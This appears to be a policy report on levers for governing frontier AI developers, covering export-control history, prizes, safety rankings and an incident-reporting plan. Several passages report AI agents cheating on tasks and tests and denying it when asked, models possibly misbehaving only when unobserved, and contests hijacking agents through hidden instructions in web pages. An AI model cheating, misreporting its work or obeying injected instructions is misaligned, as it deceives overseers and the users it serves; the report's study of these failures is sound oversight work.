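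Congress could keep emergency orders fast and fix their other flaws with a clause such as this: *An emergency order lapses after 14 days unless the department gives the developer its evidence in writing, names a test that would end the order, and applies the same test to every comparable model on sale.* In June, the last requirement would have forced officials either to restrict several companies' models or to admit that the jailbreak added little. A developer can train a filter to pass a named test and leave similar gaps open, so the department should be free to vary the test's details, but not its subject.

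### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to control a fast-moving technology through export licences. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so the limit kept foreign messages readable to the National Security Agency. By 1995, a French student could find a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers.

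In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered strong encryption for phone calls through the Clipper chip, on the condition that two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, for use with a warrant. Buying it was voluntary, but officials hoped that federal purchases and easier export licences would make it the standard, and agencies bought thousands of phones that contained it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and the chip failed.

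The administration then attached the condition directly to exports. From the end of 1996, companies could sell 56-bit encryption products abroad for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted products with key recovery either. Officials relaxed the limits in 1998 and removed most of them in January 2000.

US export controls on encryption collapsed mainly because the United States was not the only supplier. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Code was also easy to move, and supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, legally exported its source code as a printed book. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated free speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government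 changed its rules before the rehearing, so it remains unsettled whether requiring a licence to publish AI models would violate free speech.

In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections between modern computers. Like encryption software, model weights are easy to copy, and other countries make good models too, so limits on weights are likely to fail in similar ways. Advanced chips have far fewer makers, which is a good reason to expect controls on them to last longer.

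### High-performance computers

Powerful computers help design nuclear weapons, so the US government required a licence to export machines above a set speed. Ordinary computers kept reaching that speed, and the government kept raising it. In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 million operations a second. By 2002 the limit for all buyers there was 190,000 million, 95 times as high. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer exceeded the limit then in force, and the company ran advertisements joking that the government considered it a weapon.

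Part of the delay came from Congress, which in November 1997 required the president to wait 180 days before raising the limit. Buyers could also link many small machines that were each below it. The November 2026 rule addresses linking by counting linked data centres together, but the problem of outdated limits has already returned. The speed above which officials apply a presumption of refusal to chip sales to China rose from 4,800 TPP to 21,000 in just over two years.

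The limits may have kept the fastest machines out of weapons laboratories for a few years, which may be all that such a rule can achieve, so raising a threshold doesn't prove that it failed. Nobody has shown how much the limits delayed any weapons programme, so the case is evidence of how thresholds become outdated but offers very little evidence of their benefits. A legislature could avoid repeated emergency changes by tying the limit to the best chips on general sale and having officials recalculate it every six months.

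### Satellites after 1999

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites crashed, and engineers from the satellite makers helped investigate. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. It required the State Department, from March 1999, to license commercial satellites and their parts as weapons, even for sale to allies.

American manufacturers' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005 by one estimate, and from 83 percent to about 50 percent by another. The figures depend on which years and satellites the analysts counted. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed the rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, but they had an interest in reporting a high figure.

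Other causes are plausible, since telephone and internet companies ordered far fewer satellites after the crash of 2000 and European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway. No study has a comparison group that could separate these effects, but there is direct evidence of one kind of leakage. A European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites free of American parts, and China launched several. The claim was partly false. In 2013 the State Department penalised an American supplier, Aeroflex, whose components had ended up in such satellites.

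Officials came to see the 1999 classification of satellites as a mistake years before it was changed, but they couldn't correct it themselves because it was written into a statute. In 2013 Congress let the president move most satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter rules, and the change took effect in late 2014. By contrast, Lutnick withdrew his letter to Anthropic after 18 days, and could send another just as easily. A statute that expires after a few years unless Congress renews it would give developers stable terms and still make lawmakers look at the market again.

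## Rewarding developers with prizes, recognition or faster approval

Governments can reward developers as well as withhold things they need. The best-known rewards are cash prizes, such as the £20,000 that Britain promised in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea, but prizes paid by the treasury are a form of government spending. The remaining options are recognition, prize money from private sponsors, and favourable treatment that only officials can give.

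| Reward | What the winner gets | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medal or public ranking | Reputation with customers and recruits | Staff who run the tests | The winner turns careless and keeps the medal |
| Privately sponsored prize | Cash and publicity | Sponsors | Sponsors pick a target that suits them |
| Voucher for a faster decision | Earlier sales | Other applicants, who wait longer | Companies earn it for work they had already done |
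| Early access to government data or testers | Knowledge that no company can buy | Agency staff | The developers who most need help don't qualify |
| Trusted-partner status | Fewer checks | The public, if the trust is misplaced | Nobody rechecks the members |

Since 2010, US law has let federal agencies run prize contests and accept private money for them, as long as donors get no special consideration in return.

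### What a contest has to settle

Contest designers must decide what counts as winning, who judges, what the losers keep, and how to stop entrants from optimising for the test instead of solving the problem. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, a private body that promoted better farming, found sensible answers in the nineteenth century. It held farm machinery contests at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939.

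The society announced its targets a year ahead and measured the results. At ploughing trials, its engineers used an instrument to record how hard the horses had to pull. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. They awarded the medal the next year to an improved machine by the American Cyrus McCormick.

The society's engineers judged the entries, and from 1847 they kept the public out until they had finished, to prevent trickery. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, when a typical cash prize was about £50. The testing that makes a medal worth winning costs far more than the medal. Awards mean less when the judging is less rigorous. In *Going for Gold*, Zorina Khan (2021) studied industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874 and found that winners tended to come from more privileged classes than patent holders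 did, and that the awards bore no relation to an invention's commercial success.

Losing exhibitors at the English shows kept their patents, and from 1851 the law also protected unpatented machines on display. A frontier developer risks more by entering, because competitors would use a public defeat in their sales pitches. To reduce that risk, organisers can name only the winners or hide the models' identities during the contest. The AI security company Gray Swan hides them in its public Arena, where people compete to break models' safeguards.

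AI models can also cheat on a test without their developers' encouragement. In July 2026 UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published an analysis of how models behaved in its hacking tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models broke the rules and most did not admit it when asked. The institute had another model read the full record of each attempt and treated the resulting count of cheating as a minimum. Contest judges would also need a full record of what the model did, as well as secret questions, because a model can reach a correct answer by cheating.

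### Medals compared with money

The English society offered cash for some machines and medals for others. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patent records and compared the same type of machine in years with more and fewer prizes. Doubling the cash on offer increased entries by about 7 percent, and each additional medal increased them by about 12 percent.

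For patents, the best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its contests among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle and so could not simply pick fields that were already booming. In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents, and doubling the cash with less than 1 percent more. Cash awards covered only about a third of the price of a single winning machine. Farmers couldn't test a reaper in a showroom, so a medal gave them evidence that the machine worked.

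The comparison has weaknesses. Brunt and colleagues found no reliable effect on patents over the whole century. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the years they studied, often together with cash, and in some of their calculations the medals' effect on entries faded once they accounted for the cash. In the version published in 2012, they also accept that part of the gain came from inventors switching from other work.

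Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that after the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 in London, American patenting rose 40 percent more for prize-winning exhibits than for the others. A second comparison, using technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American*, suggested that publicity was an important part of the effect.

Prizes attract fewer good entries when inventors can make more money another way. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan examined several thousand awards made by Britain's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it instead of seeking a prize. An AI developer is similarly unlikely to reveal a commercial secret to win a medal.

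### A winning refrigerator that sold poorly

In 1992, 24 American electric utilities, public and private, offered $30 million for a refrigerator that used at least 25 percent less energy than the coming federal standard allowed. The utilities' customers paid for the contest through their bills. *Super Efficient Refrigerator Program* (1995) describes it as an attempt to make the market demand better products. Fourteen manufacturers submitted proposals, and in June 1993 the utilities chose Whirlpool, which promised to deliver 250,000 refrigerators to homes in their areas.

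Whirlpool met the technical target, but when it offered a nearly identical model nationwide in 1995, few people wanted one at about $1,500. The company stopped national sales and blamed poor market acceptance, according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators*. The contest version stayed on sale in areas where the utilities were paying.

The contest may still have helped regulators, because federal standards that took effect in 2001 required roughly the same savings. But it shows that a prize can produce an invention without getting people to use it. A safety technique that makes a model slower, or makes it refuse more harmless requests, could also go unused unless a law or a large customer requires it.

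### Vouchers for a faster decision

In 2007 Congress created a reward for companies that develop medicines for neglected tropical diseases, whose patients are mostly too poor to be a profitable market. When the FDA approves such a drug, the company receives a voucher for a faster review of any other drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Congress later extended the vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases and treatments for threats such as bioterrorism.

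The FDA awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019, and companies sold 17 of them for between about $67 million and $350 million each, according to GAO, Congress's auditors. But GAO's *Priority Review Vouchers* (2020) found few studies of the programme, and those found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies GAO interviewed said the vouchers had been a factor in their decisions, but these companies stood to gain from keeping the programme.

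One of the better studies, by Thomas Hwang and colleagues in 2019, compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which did not earn vouchers. The vouchers did not increase the number of new drugs entering trials, but more drugs moved from the first stage of testing to the second.

Part of the problem was that companies could earn a voucher for old work. Knight Therapeutics received one in 2014 for a leishmaniasis drug that India had approved in 2002, and sold the voucher for $125 million. Congress began requiring new clinical research in 2017. The FDA also complained that its staff had to hurry through reviews of drugs that didn't deserve priority, and in 2016 it called for an end to the vouchers.

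American AI developers need no licence to release a model, so there is currently little to speed up. That would change if Congress required testing before release. In the earlier example of a new model that adds 5 percent to sales of $50 billion a year, cutting the wait from 30 days to 10 would be worth about $137 million in revenue, well within the range of prices for the drug vouchers.

A developer should not be able to sell a voucher for faster approval, because a careful company's good record is no evidence that the buyer's model is safe. The voucher also should not exempt a model from any part of a test. Officials could instead promise to start testing immediately for developers that submit complete, usable records. This would shorten the wait without weakening the test.

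### Trusted status and access to government knowledge

Executive Order 14409 uses the term "trusted partner" for organisations that receive a model early, but governments can also give trusted status to companies they regulate. Since 2001 American customs officials have run a programme that promises fewer inspections to importers that secure their supply chains. In 2017 government auditors found that members' shipments did not consistently face fewer inspections or shorter delays than others, though the agency's data was too unreliable to be sure. Companies that see no benefit will stop trying to qualify.

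Impressive averages among trusted companies can also mislead. Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme whose members fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But the programme generally admits only workplaces whose rates are already below average.

Officials can also offer knowledge that developers can't get elsewhere. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter to spot dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not have checked the filter properly alone, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But this kind of help is a poor reward, because careless developers need government testers more than careful ones do, and withholding them as a punishment leaves the public worse off. Privileges that don't affect safety, such as early access to valuable public data, make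 better rewards for good conduct.

### What a prize is worth to a company this large

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used prize money to get teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Its AI Cyber Challenge paid out $29.5 million between 2023 and 2025. In the final, seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 genuine flaws in widely used software.

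The money mattered to the competitors. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, each finalist won $2 million before the last round, and the winning team, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won another $4 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the teams with models but did not compete. OpenAI now earns $4 million in about 42 minutes, so a prize of that size would hardly affect its plans.

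Private sponsors already pay for smaller contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that ran until November 2, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Contestants hid instructions in web pages and other material to hijack AI agents. The sponsors want these flaws found because customers won't trust an agent that a web page can take over. They have less reason to pay outsiders to expose problems that would delay a launch.

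Recognition is more likely to influence the developers themselves, since they compete for researchers and business customers. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices. He models it on the Baldrige award and cites an estimate that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. That estimate relies on applicants' reports of their own gains, so it is weak evidence of what a similar medal would do for AI.

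Companies can game prestige if the judging is weak or the standard slips, although Arbel argues that it is hard to game. If only the five leading American developers competed for three medals a year, each could have one within two years. Judges therefore need the right to award nothing, as the farm society's judges had. A president is a poor choice of judge, especially when the administration is in court against a likely candidate.

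When a government gives a company an award, it also ties its own reputation to the company's future conduct. In April 2010 BP was a finalist for a federal offshore safety award when the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the company, exploded and killed 11 people. The government postponed the ceremony. An AI safety award should expire after a year, and officials should be able to withdraw it sooner.

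### Public rankings of model behaviour

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly reports how models behave on 17 sets of its safety tests. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One set puts agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete an ordinary task. Another measures how often attackers can get models to help with chemical weapons.

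| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to a business choosing an agent, and the business could not easily measure them itself. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes companies will start to compete on safety as they do on ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They would have good reason to, because a ranking that moved 1 percent of Anthropic's sales would shift about $680 million a year at the third-quarter rate, far more than any prize in this field.

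A single ranking would mislead customers, because the order changes with the test. Google's models fill half of the table above, from third place to last place. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against hidden instructions. Attackers broke it within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A low failure rate can also mean many failures, since an agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs.

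Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls the results, but it also sells testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. NIST could reduce suspicion of bias by repeating a random sample of the tests and publishing any differences in the results. This would take staff time but no new programme.

The tracker also measures models rather than companies. OpenAI has the best score on cheating, but that score doesn't reflect its month-long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does grade companies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+, after reviewing areas such as governance and planning for extreme risks. Those grades depend much more on the reviewers' judgement, so a company can more easily dismiss a poor grade.

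If a ranking's scores improve but real incidents don't decline, the ranking is no longer useful. Developers would have learned to do well in its scenarios, and the organisers would need new ones.

### A problem a prize could solve, and one it could not

Hidden instructions are a good subject for a prize. Judges can see whether an attack succeeded and repeat the test, and every developer would benefit from a defence. Many researchers outside the large companies could also contribute. Kahn reports that the best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, though newer attacks demand more technical skill.

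The prize terms could read: *The medal goes to the first defence that stops at least 999 of every 1,000 new attacks, on models from two developers, while the agents still complete 98 percent of the ordinary tasks they could do before. Attackers may study the defence for three months before the final test. The winner must let anyone use it free of charge. If no entry qualifies, the judges make no award.* Without the requirement on ordinary tasks, an entrant could win with a defence that made the agent refuse nearly everything, and no customer would buy such an agent.

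Restraint in deployment is a much worse subject for a prize, because judges would have to reward something that didn't happen. A company that holds back a model may be protecting the public, or the model may be unfinished or too expensive to run. The company could also be advertising the model's power by calling it too dangerous to release. Judges could not tell these cases apart without the company's internal records.

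Even with perfect information, the reward would be too small. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay costs a developer about $205 million in sales, and rivals can use the month to win its customers. A medal might sway a company that was nearly indifferent about delaying, but it would not stop one that expects to lose its lead by waiting, which is the case that worries officials most.

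## Combining levers and checking whether they work

Most levers have a gap that another lever can fill, so a government that wants a large change will usually need several. The plan below combines five and aims to have every frontier developer selling in the United States report serious incidents within 72 hours and let an outsider investigate them by the end of 2027.

Existing rules don't achieve this. GovAI points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public learned of the 2026 break-ins only through independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers that chose to speak.

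### A plan for 2027

| By | Step | Who acts | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Order developers to list every serious incident of 2026 | FTC | Its power to demand special reports from companies |
| February 28 | Publish the definition of a serious incident | NIST, with the NSA and CISA | NIST's authority to issue voluntary guidance |
| April 30 | Open the reporting channel | CAISI (now CAISSI) | The same authority, plus budget office approval of the form |
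| April 30 | Publish the terms of immunity | FTC, Justice and Commerce departments | Their discretion over which cases to bring |
| July 31 | Add a reporting and investigation clause to AI contracts | GSA | Federal purchasing law |
| December 31 | Create a legal duty, a power to investigate and a penalty | Congress, or California if Congress fails | A new statute |

The FTC can order a company to answer written questions about its business without suspecting it of an offence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Stan notes, so the task force could arrange the order quickly. The answers would show how many incidents occurred before the new rules began.

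The next step is to define an incident, because officials can't forgive or punish an event they haven't defined. NIST could start from the federal guidance of October 2026 and add a short list of events that always count. The definition must cover models in testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) covers only incidents after deployment, so it would have excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

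CAISI should receive the reports because, like NASA in aviation, it can't punish anyone. But Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI has no power to make developers report, so the channel would start as voluntary. Under federal paperwork law, the White House budget office must approve a standard form that an agency sends to most of an industry. Approval usually takes months, so CAISI would need the emergency procedure. The channel should also accept reports from the public, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends. Those reports will later help officials estimate what developers left out.

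A developer would be immune from federal penalties if it reported fully within 72 hours, kept its records and admitted an investigator. The agencies should publish these terms in draft when the FTC sends its order in January. The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and without the draft terms their lawyers will treat every question as part of that investigation.

The GSA can add the contract clause quickly, as it did with its AI clause in October 2026. To survive a court challenge, the clause should cover any model that shares training or testing systems with the one an agency buys, because that links it more closely to the purchase than covering everything the company does would. CAISI would choose the investigator from an approved list.

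These five steps need no new statute, but the sixth does. Without it, a developer that sells nothing to the government can refuse to report or admit an investigator. A federal bill may not become law in time, since President Trump could veto it. If no bill is close to passing by June, California's legislators could amend SB 53 before their session ends in September. An ordinary amendment would take effect on January 1, 2028, a day after the target, but the legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

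### The staff an agency would need

This estimate assumes that eight developers are covered and that each employee does 1,500 hours of productive work a year, after leave, training and meetings.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports | 12 from each developer, 40 hours each | 3,840 |
| Near misses, sent in quarterly batches | 4 from each developer, 60 hours each | 1,920 |
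| Investigations | 6 a year, with 4 people for 10 weeks | 9,600 |
| Searching for unreported incidents | 2 people | 3,000 |
| **Total** | | **18,360** |

That is about 13 people, or 18 with perhaps five managers, lawyers and security staff. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.5 million a year. If urgent reports tripled and investigations doubled, the office would need about 29 people. Nobody knows how many incidents a broad definition would bring in, so the FTC's count should replace these guesses. The estimate leaves out a night shift because CISA already runs a round-the-clock operations centre that could take urgent calls.

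Federal hiring takes about 100 days on average, and security clearances can take longer, so the office would have to open with staff on loan from CISA, NIST and the NSA. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this kind of capacity early, because those that wait until the danger is obvious may have no time left. They accept that this costs public money. Borrowing 18 people avoids new spending, but it takes them away from other work.

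The harder problem is finding staff who can understand a developer's records without the developer's help. Companies pay such people far more than the government does. Help such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised in June 2026 makes the agency more dependent on developers. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent leadership and staff changes have affected CAISI's capacity and independence (WilmerHale).

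Mehta's proposed response groups would include technical staff from developers but stay independent of the company whose report they were examining. Agencies can also borrow researchers from universities and non-profit organisations under a 1970 law. Officials can measure how much they depend on developers by counting how often an investigator reproduced the developer's main finding from raw records. If that almost never happens, the investigators are only reviewing the developer's account.

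### How the levers help and undo one another

A developer that has immunity for what it reports but no duty to report could file twenty harmless near misses to look open and leave out the one that would embarrass it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs protection from liability with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The plan does the same, but only from December, so officials should expect reports filed between April and December to make developers look better than they are.

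A daily fine with no cap can discourage a company that has missed a reporting deadline from coming forward. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for each day that a developer violated an emergency order. If a legislature used the same formula for late reports, a developer that found an incident it should have reported 200 days earlier could be fined up to $2 billion. The maximum would be the same whether the company confessed or was caught that day, so it would do better to keep quiet and hope nobody found out.

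A company that cares only about money confesses when C ≤ p × F, where C is the cost of confessing, p is the chance that someone else will expose the incident, and F is the fine if they do. If both C and F are $2 billion, it confesses only if exposure is certain. If the law caps the fine for a late confession at $10 million, C falls to that amount and the company confesses whenever p is above 0.5 percent. It still has a reason to report on time, because doing so costs nothing.

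The contract clause may affect companies that never sign it. Someone suing one of them for negligence could point out that federal suppliers report within 72 hours and keep their records. The clause would then influence more companies at no cost to the government, but developers would also have a reason to fight for weaker wording, since any of it could be used against them in court. A developer could also argue that it was careful because it met the clause, so the GSA should state that the clause is a minimum and that meeting it doesn't prove reasonable care.

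Other government actions could undermine the plan. Since the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, developers have had reason to fear that admitting a flaw will get a model pulled from the market. The Commerce Department should promise never to issue an export order because of a report alone, while remaining free to act on a danger it can prove. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk also leaves a gap, because a company that can't get some federal contracts won't be bound by the clause in them, and Anthropic is one of the most important developers to cover.

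Public rankings can also do damage. If newspapers rank developers by the number of incidents they report, the most honest company will come last. CAISI should publish incident totals and lessons, and name only developers that hid something.

### Federal and state law

A company can usually comply with two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Immunity is harder to coordinate, because federal agencies' promises don't bind the states. Only Congress can keep a frank report out of a state's lawsuit, by barring it as evidence or by overriding state law.

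Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the second course in the Great American AI Act, a House draft they released on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could apply to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft also offered companies an extension of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

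On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier parts as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute blog post, the bill shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and counted loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Its override covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting, but had no end date.

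That version did not tie the override of state laws to the federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties as compelled speech, the state laws would have stayed blocked with nothing in their place. The bill also provided no money and gave officials no power to demand documents after an incident.

No federal override of state AI laws has become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act drops the override of stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. But the idea will probably return. In December 2025 Trump ordered his science office to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce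 Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*), and a bill becomes law most easily with the president's signature.

Congress could let companies file a single report, without creating a gap in reporting, with a clause such as this: *A developer that reports an event to the federal channel within 72 hours has met any state duty to report it. This section has no effect while the federal duty is suspended, repealed or unenforced.* California would no longer get separate reports but could still sue over the harm.

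### Leakage to Chinese open-weight models

A reporting duty on developers can't cover every model in use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks replacing one could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

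Alibaba can't see what its model does on Airbnb's servers, so it couldn't report an incident there even if American law applied to it. Attackers can also use these models. The chairs report that someone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. NIST called that model the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

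The chairs attribute adoption to low cost, freedom to customise and performance close to the best American models, and their evidence doesn't suggest that safety rules are driving customers away. If reporting cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue $5 million a year, the expense would equal 0.01 percent of revenue, far too little to change a customer's choice. Orders that take a model off the market are more likely to drive customers away, because they need a replacement immediately. In July TechCentral.ie (2026) summarised a CNBC report that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI might help Chinese competitors.

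The chairs' wider conclusions are open to dispute. They examined three companies closely, too few to show how dependent the whole economy is, and part of their evidence is classified. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that calls for restrictions usually cite little or no evidence of a security threat. A letter from 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined, urged officials not to restrict Chinese open models (Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*). Many of the signatories would lose cheap models or customers under a ban. But their profits have no bearing on the argument in the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* that Americans can inspect public weights and that a ban would leave the models available to everyone else.

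A ban would also do little for incident reporting. Governments would do better to extend the reporting duty to any company that runs a highly capable model on its own servers and lets it act on outside systems. Airbnb or DoorDash could keep the model but would have to report if it broke into a system.

Officials can't track customers' moves to Chinese models through sales, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. They could instead ask the same few hundred large companies each year which models they run, starting before a new rule to get a baseline. If the use of Chinese models jumped soon after the rule, with no fall in their prices or improvement in their quality, that would suggest the rule had pushed customers away.

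### Measures that end with an administration

In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order to investigate major hacking incidents. The board produced a detailed account of how hackers broke into Microsoft's email service, but it could not compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American phone companies. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is established by statute and has subpoena power, has investigated crashes under presidents of both parties for about 60 years.

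Under the plan, the next president could withdraw the immunity and the NIST definition in a day. A clause in a signed contract lasts longer, because it binds the supplier until the contract ends or the agency waives it. State law doesn't depend on the president. Officials should put the same definition in all three places, so that losing one doesn't end the reporting. They should also put the immunity in a signed agreement with each developer.

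A statute isn't entirely safe either, since officials can leave it unenforced or change the rules under it. Mehta cites the American system for designating financial companies whose failure would endanger the economy, which regulators tightened in 2023 and proposed partially reversing in 2026.

### Measuring what developers leave out

The number of reports is hard to interpret by itself. It could rise because models misbehave more or because developers have become more honest, and it could fall because models have improved or because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* warns, they have learned to misbehave only when nobody is watching.

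To find out whether developers report incidents, officials need an independent source of information about them. Victims, researchers, government testers, journalists and employees will find some incidents, and officials can check whether the developer had already reported each one. A report counts only if it arrived before the developer learned that an outsider knew about the incident.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

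| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that developers reported | 60 | 90 |
| Incidents that outsiders found | 20 | 15 |
| Found by outsiders and already reported | 12 | 6 |
| Reports for each outsider discovery | 3 | 6 |
| Share of outsiders' finds already reported | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated total incidents | 100 | 225 |
| Estimated unreported incidents | 40 | 135 |

In the first year, developers reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 60 percent. If those 20 are a fair sample, the 60 incidents developers reported are also about 60 percent of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100 (60 ÷ 0.6). Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

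In the second year, the share of incidents found by outsiders that developers had already reported falls to 40 percent, and the estimated number of unreported incidents more than triples. The number of reports per outsider discovery doubles, so an agency that published only that ratio would mistake a sharp fall in the reporting rate for progress.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 outside discoveries. The true share in the first year could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, so the total could be between about 77 and 155. The estimate is also probably too low, because dramatic incidents are more likely both to reach outsiders and to be reported.

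Staged incidents give a more reliable reporting rate because officials know how many occurred. Under the contract clause, an investigator could arrange for an agent to break into a dummy server during a test, without telling the developer's monitoring team. If developers report 15 of 20 staged break-ins, the reporting rate is 75 percent. Officials should run the first round in autumn 2027, before the penalty applies, as a baseline. The FTC's list of 2026 incidents is a weaker baseline because developers compile it themselves.

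A comparison group is hard to find when a rule covers every frontier developer, but officials can create one by choosing at random which developers' records to inspect each quarter. With eight developers, they could inspect 16 of the 32 developer-quarters in a year. If a company reports far more incidents when it knows an inspector is coming, it is probably leaving some out in other quarters.

Governments can spot some warning signs without statistics, such as a victim's complaint with no matching report, a gap of a few hours in a company's records around an incident, or reports that repeatedly arrive just before a news story. A large developer that reports nothing all year deserves an early inspection.

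### When to end the measure

Officials should set the review date and the grounds for ending the rule before the rule starts, when nobody has results to defend. A review on December 1, 2028 would give them eleven months of data under the penalty, and it would come before a new president takes office in January 2029. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, should do the review, because CAISI would be judging its own work.

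Low reporting in the first year isn't enough reason to repeal the measure, because the agency may not have used its powers. The reviewers should conclude that the rule is wasting everyone's time, and recommend repeal, if the agency has inspected records and imposed penalties, developers still report staged incidents no more often than in autumn 2027, and no developer has fixed a flaw because of another's report.

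Congress should evaluate the immunity separately. If developers report only minor events while outsiders keep finding serious ones, it should withdraw the immunity but keep the reporting duty. If developers report nearly all staged incidents for two years and serious incidents become rare, it could replace the 72-hour notices with quarterly summaries for everything except break-ins and thefts of model weights.
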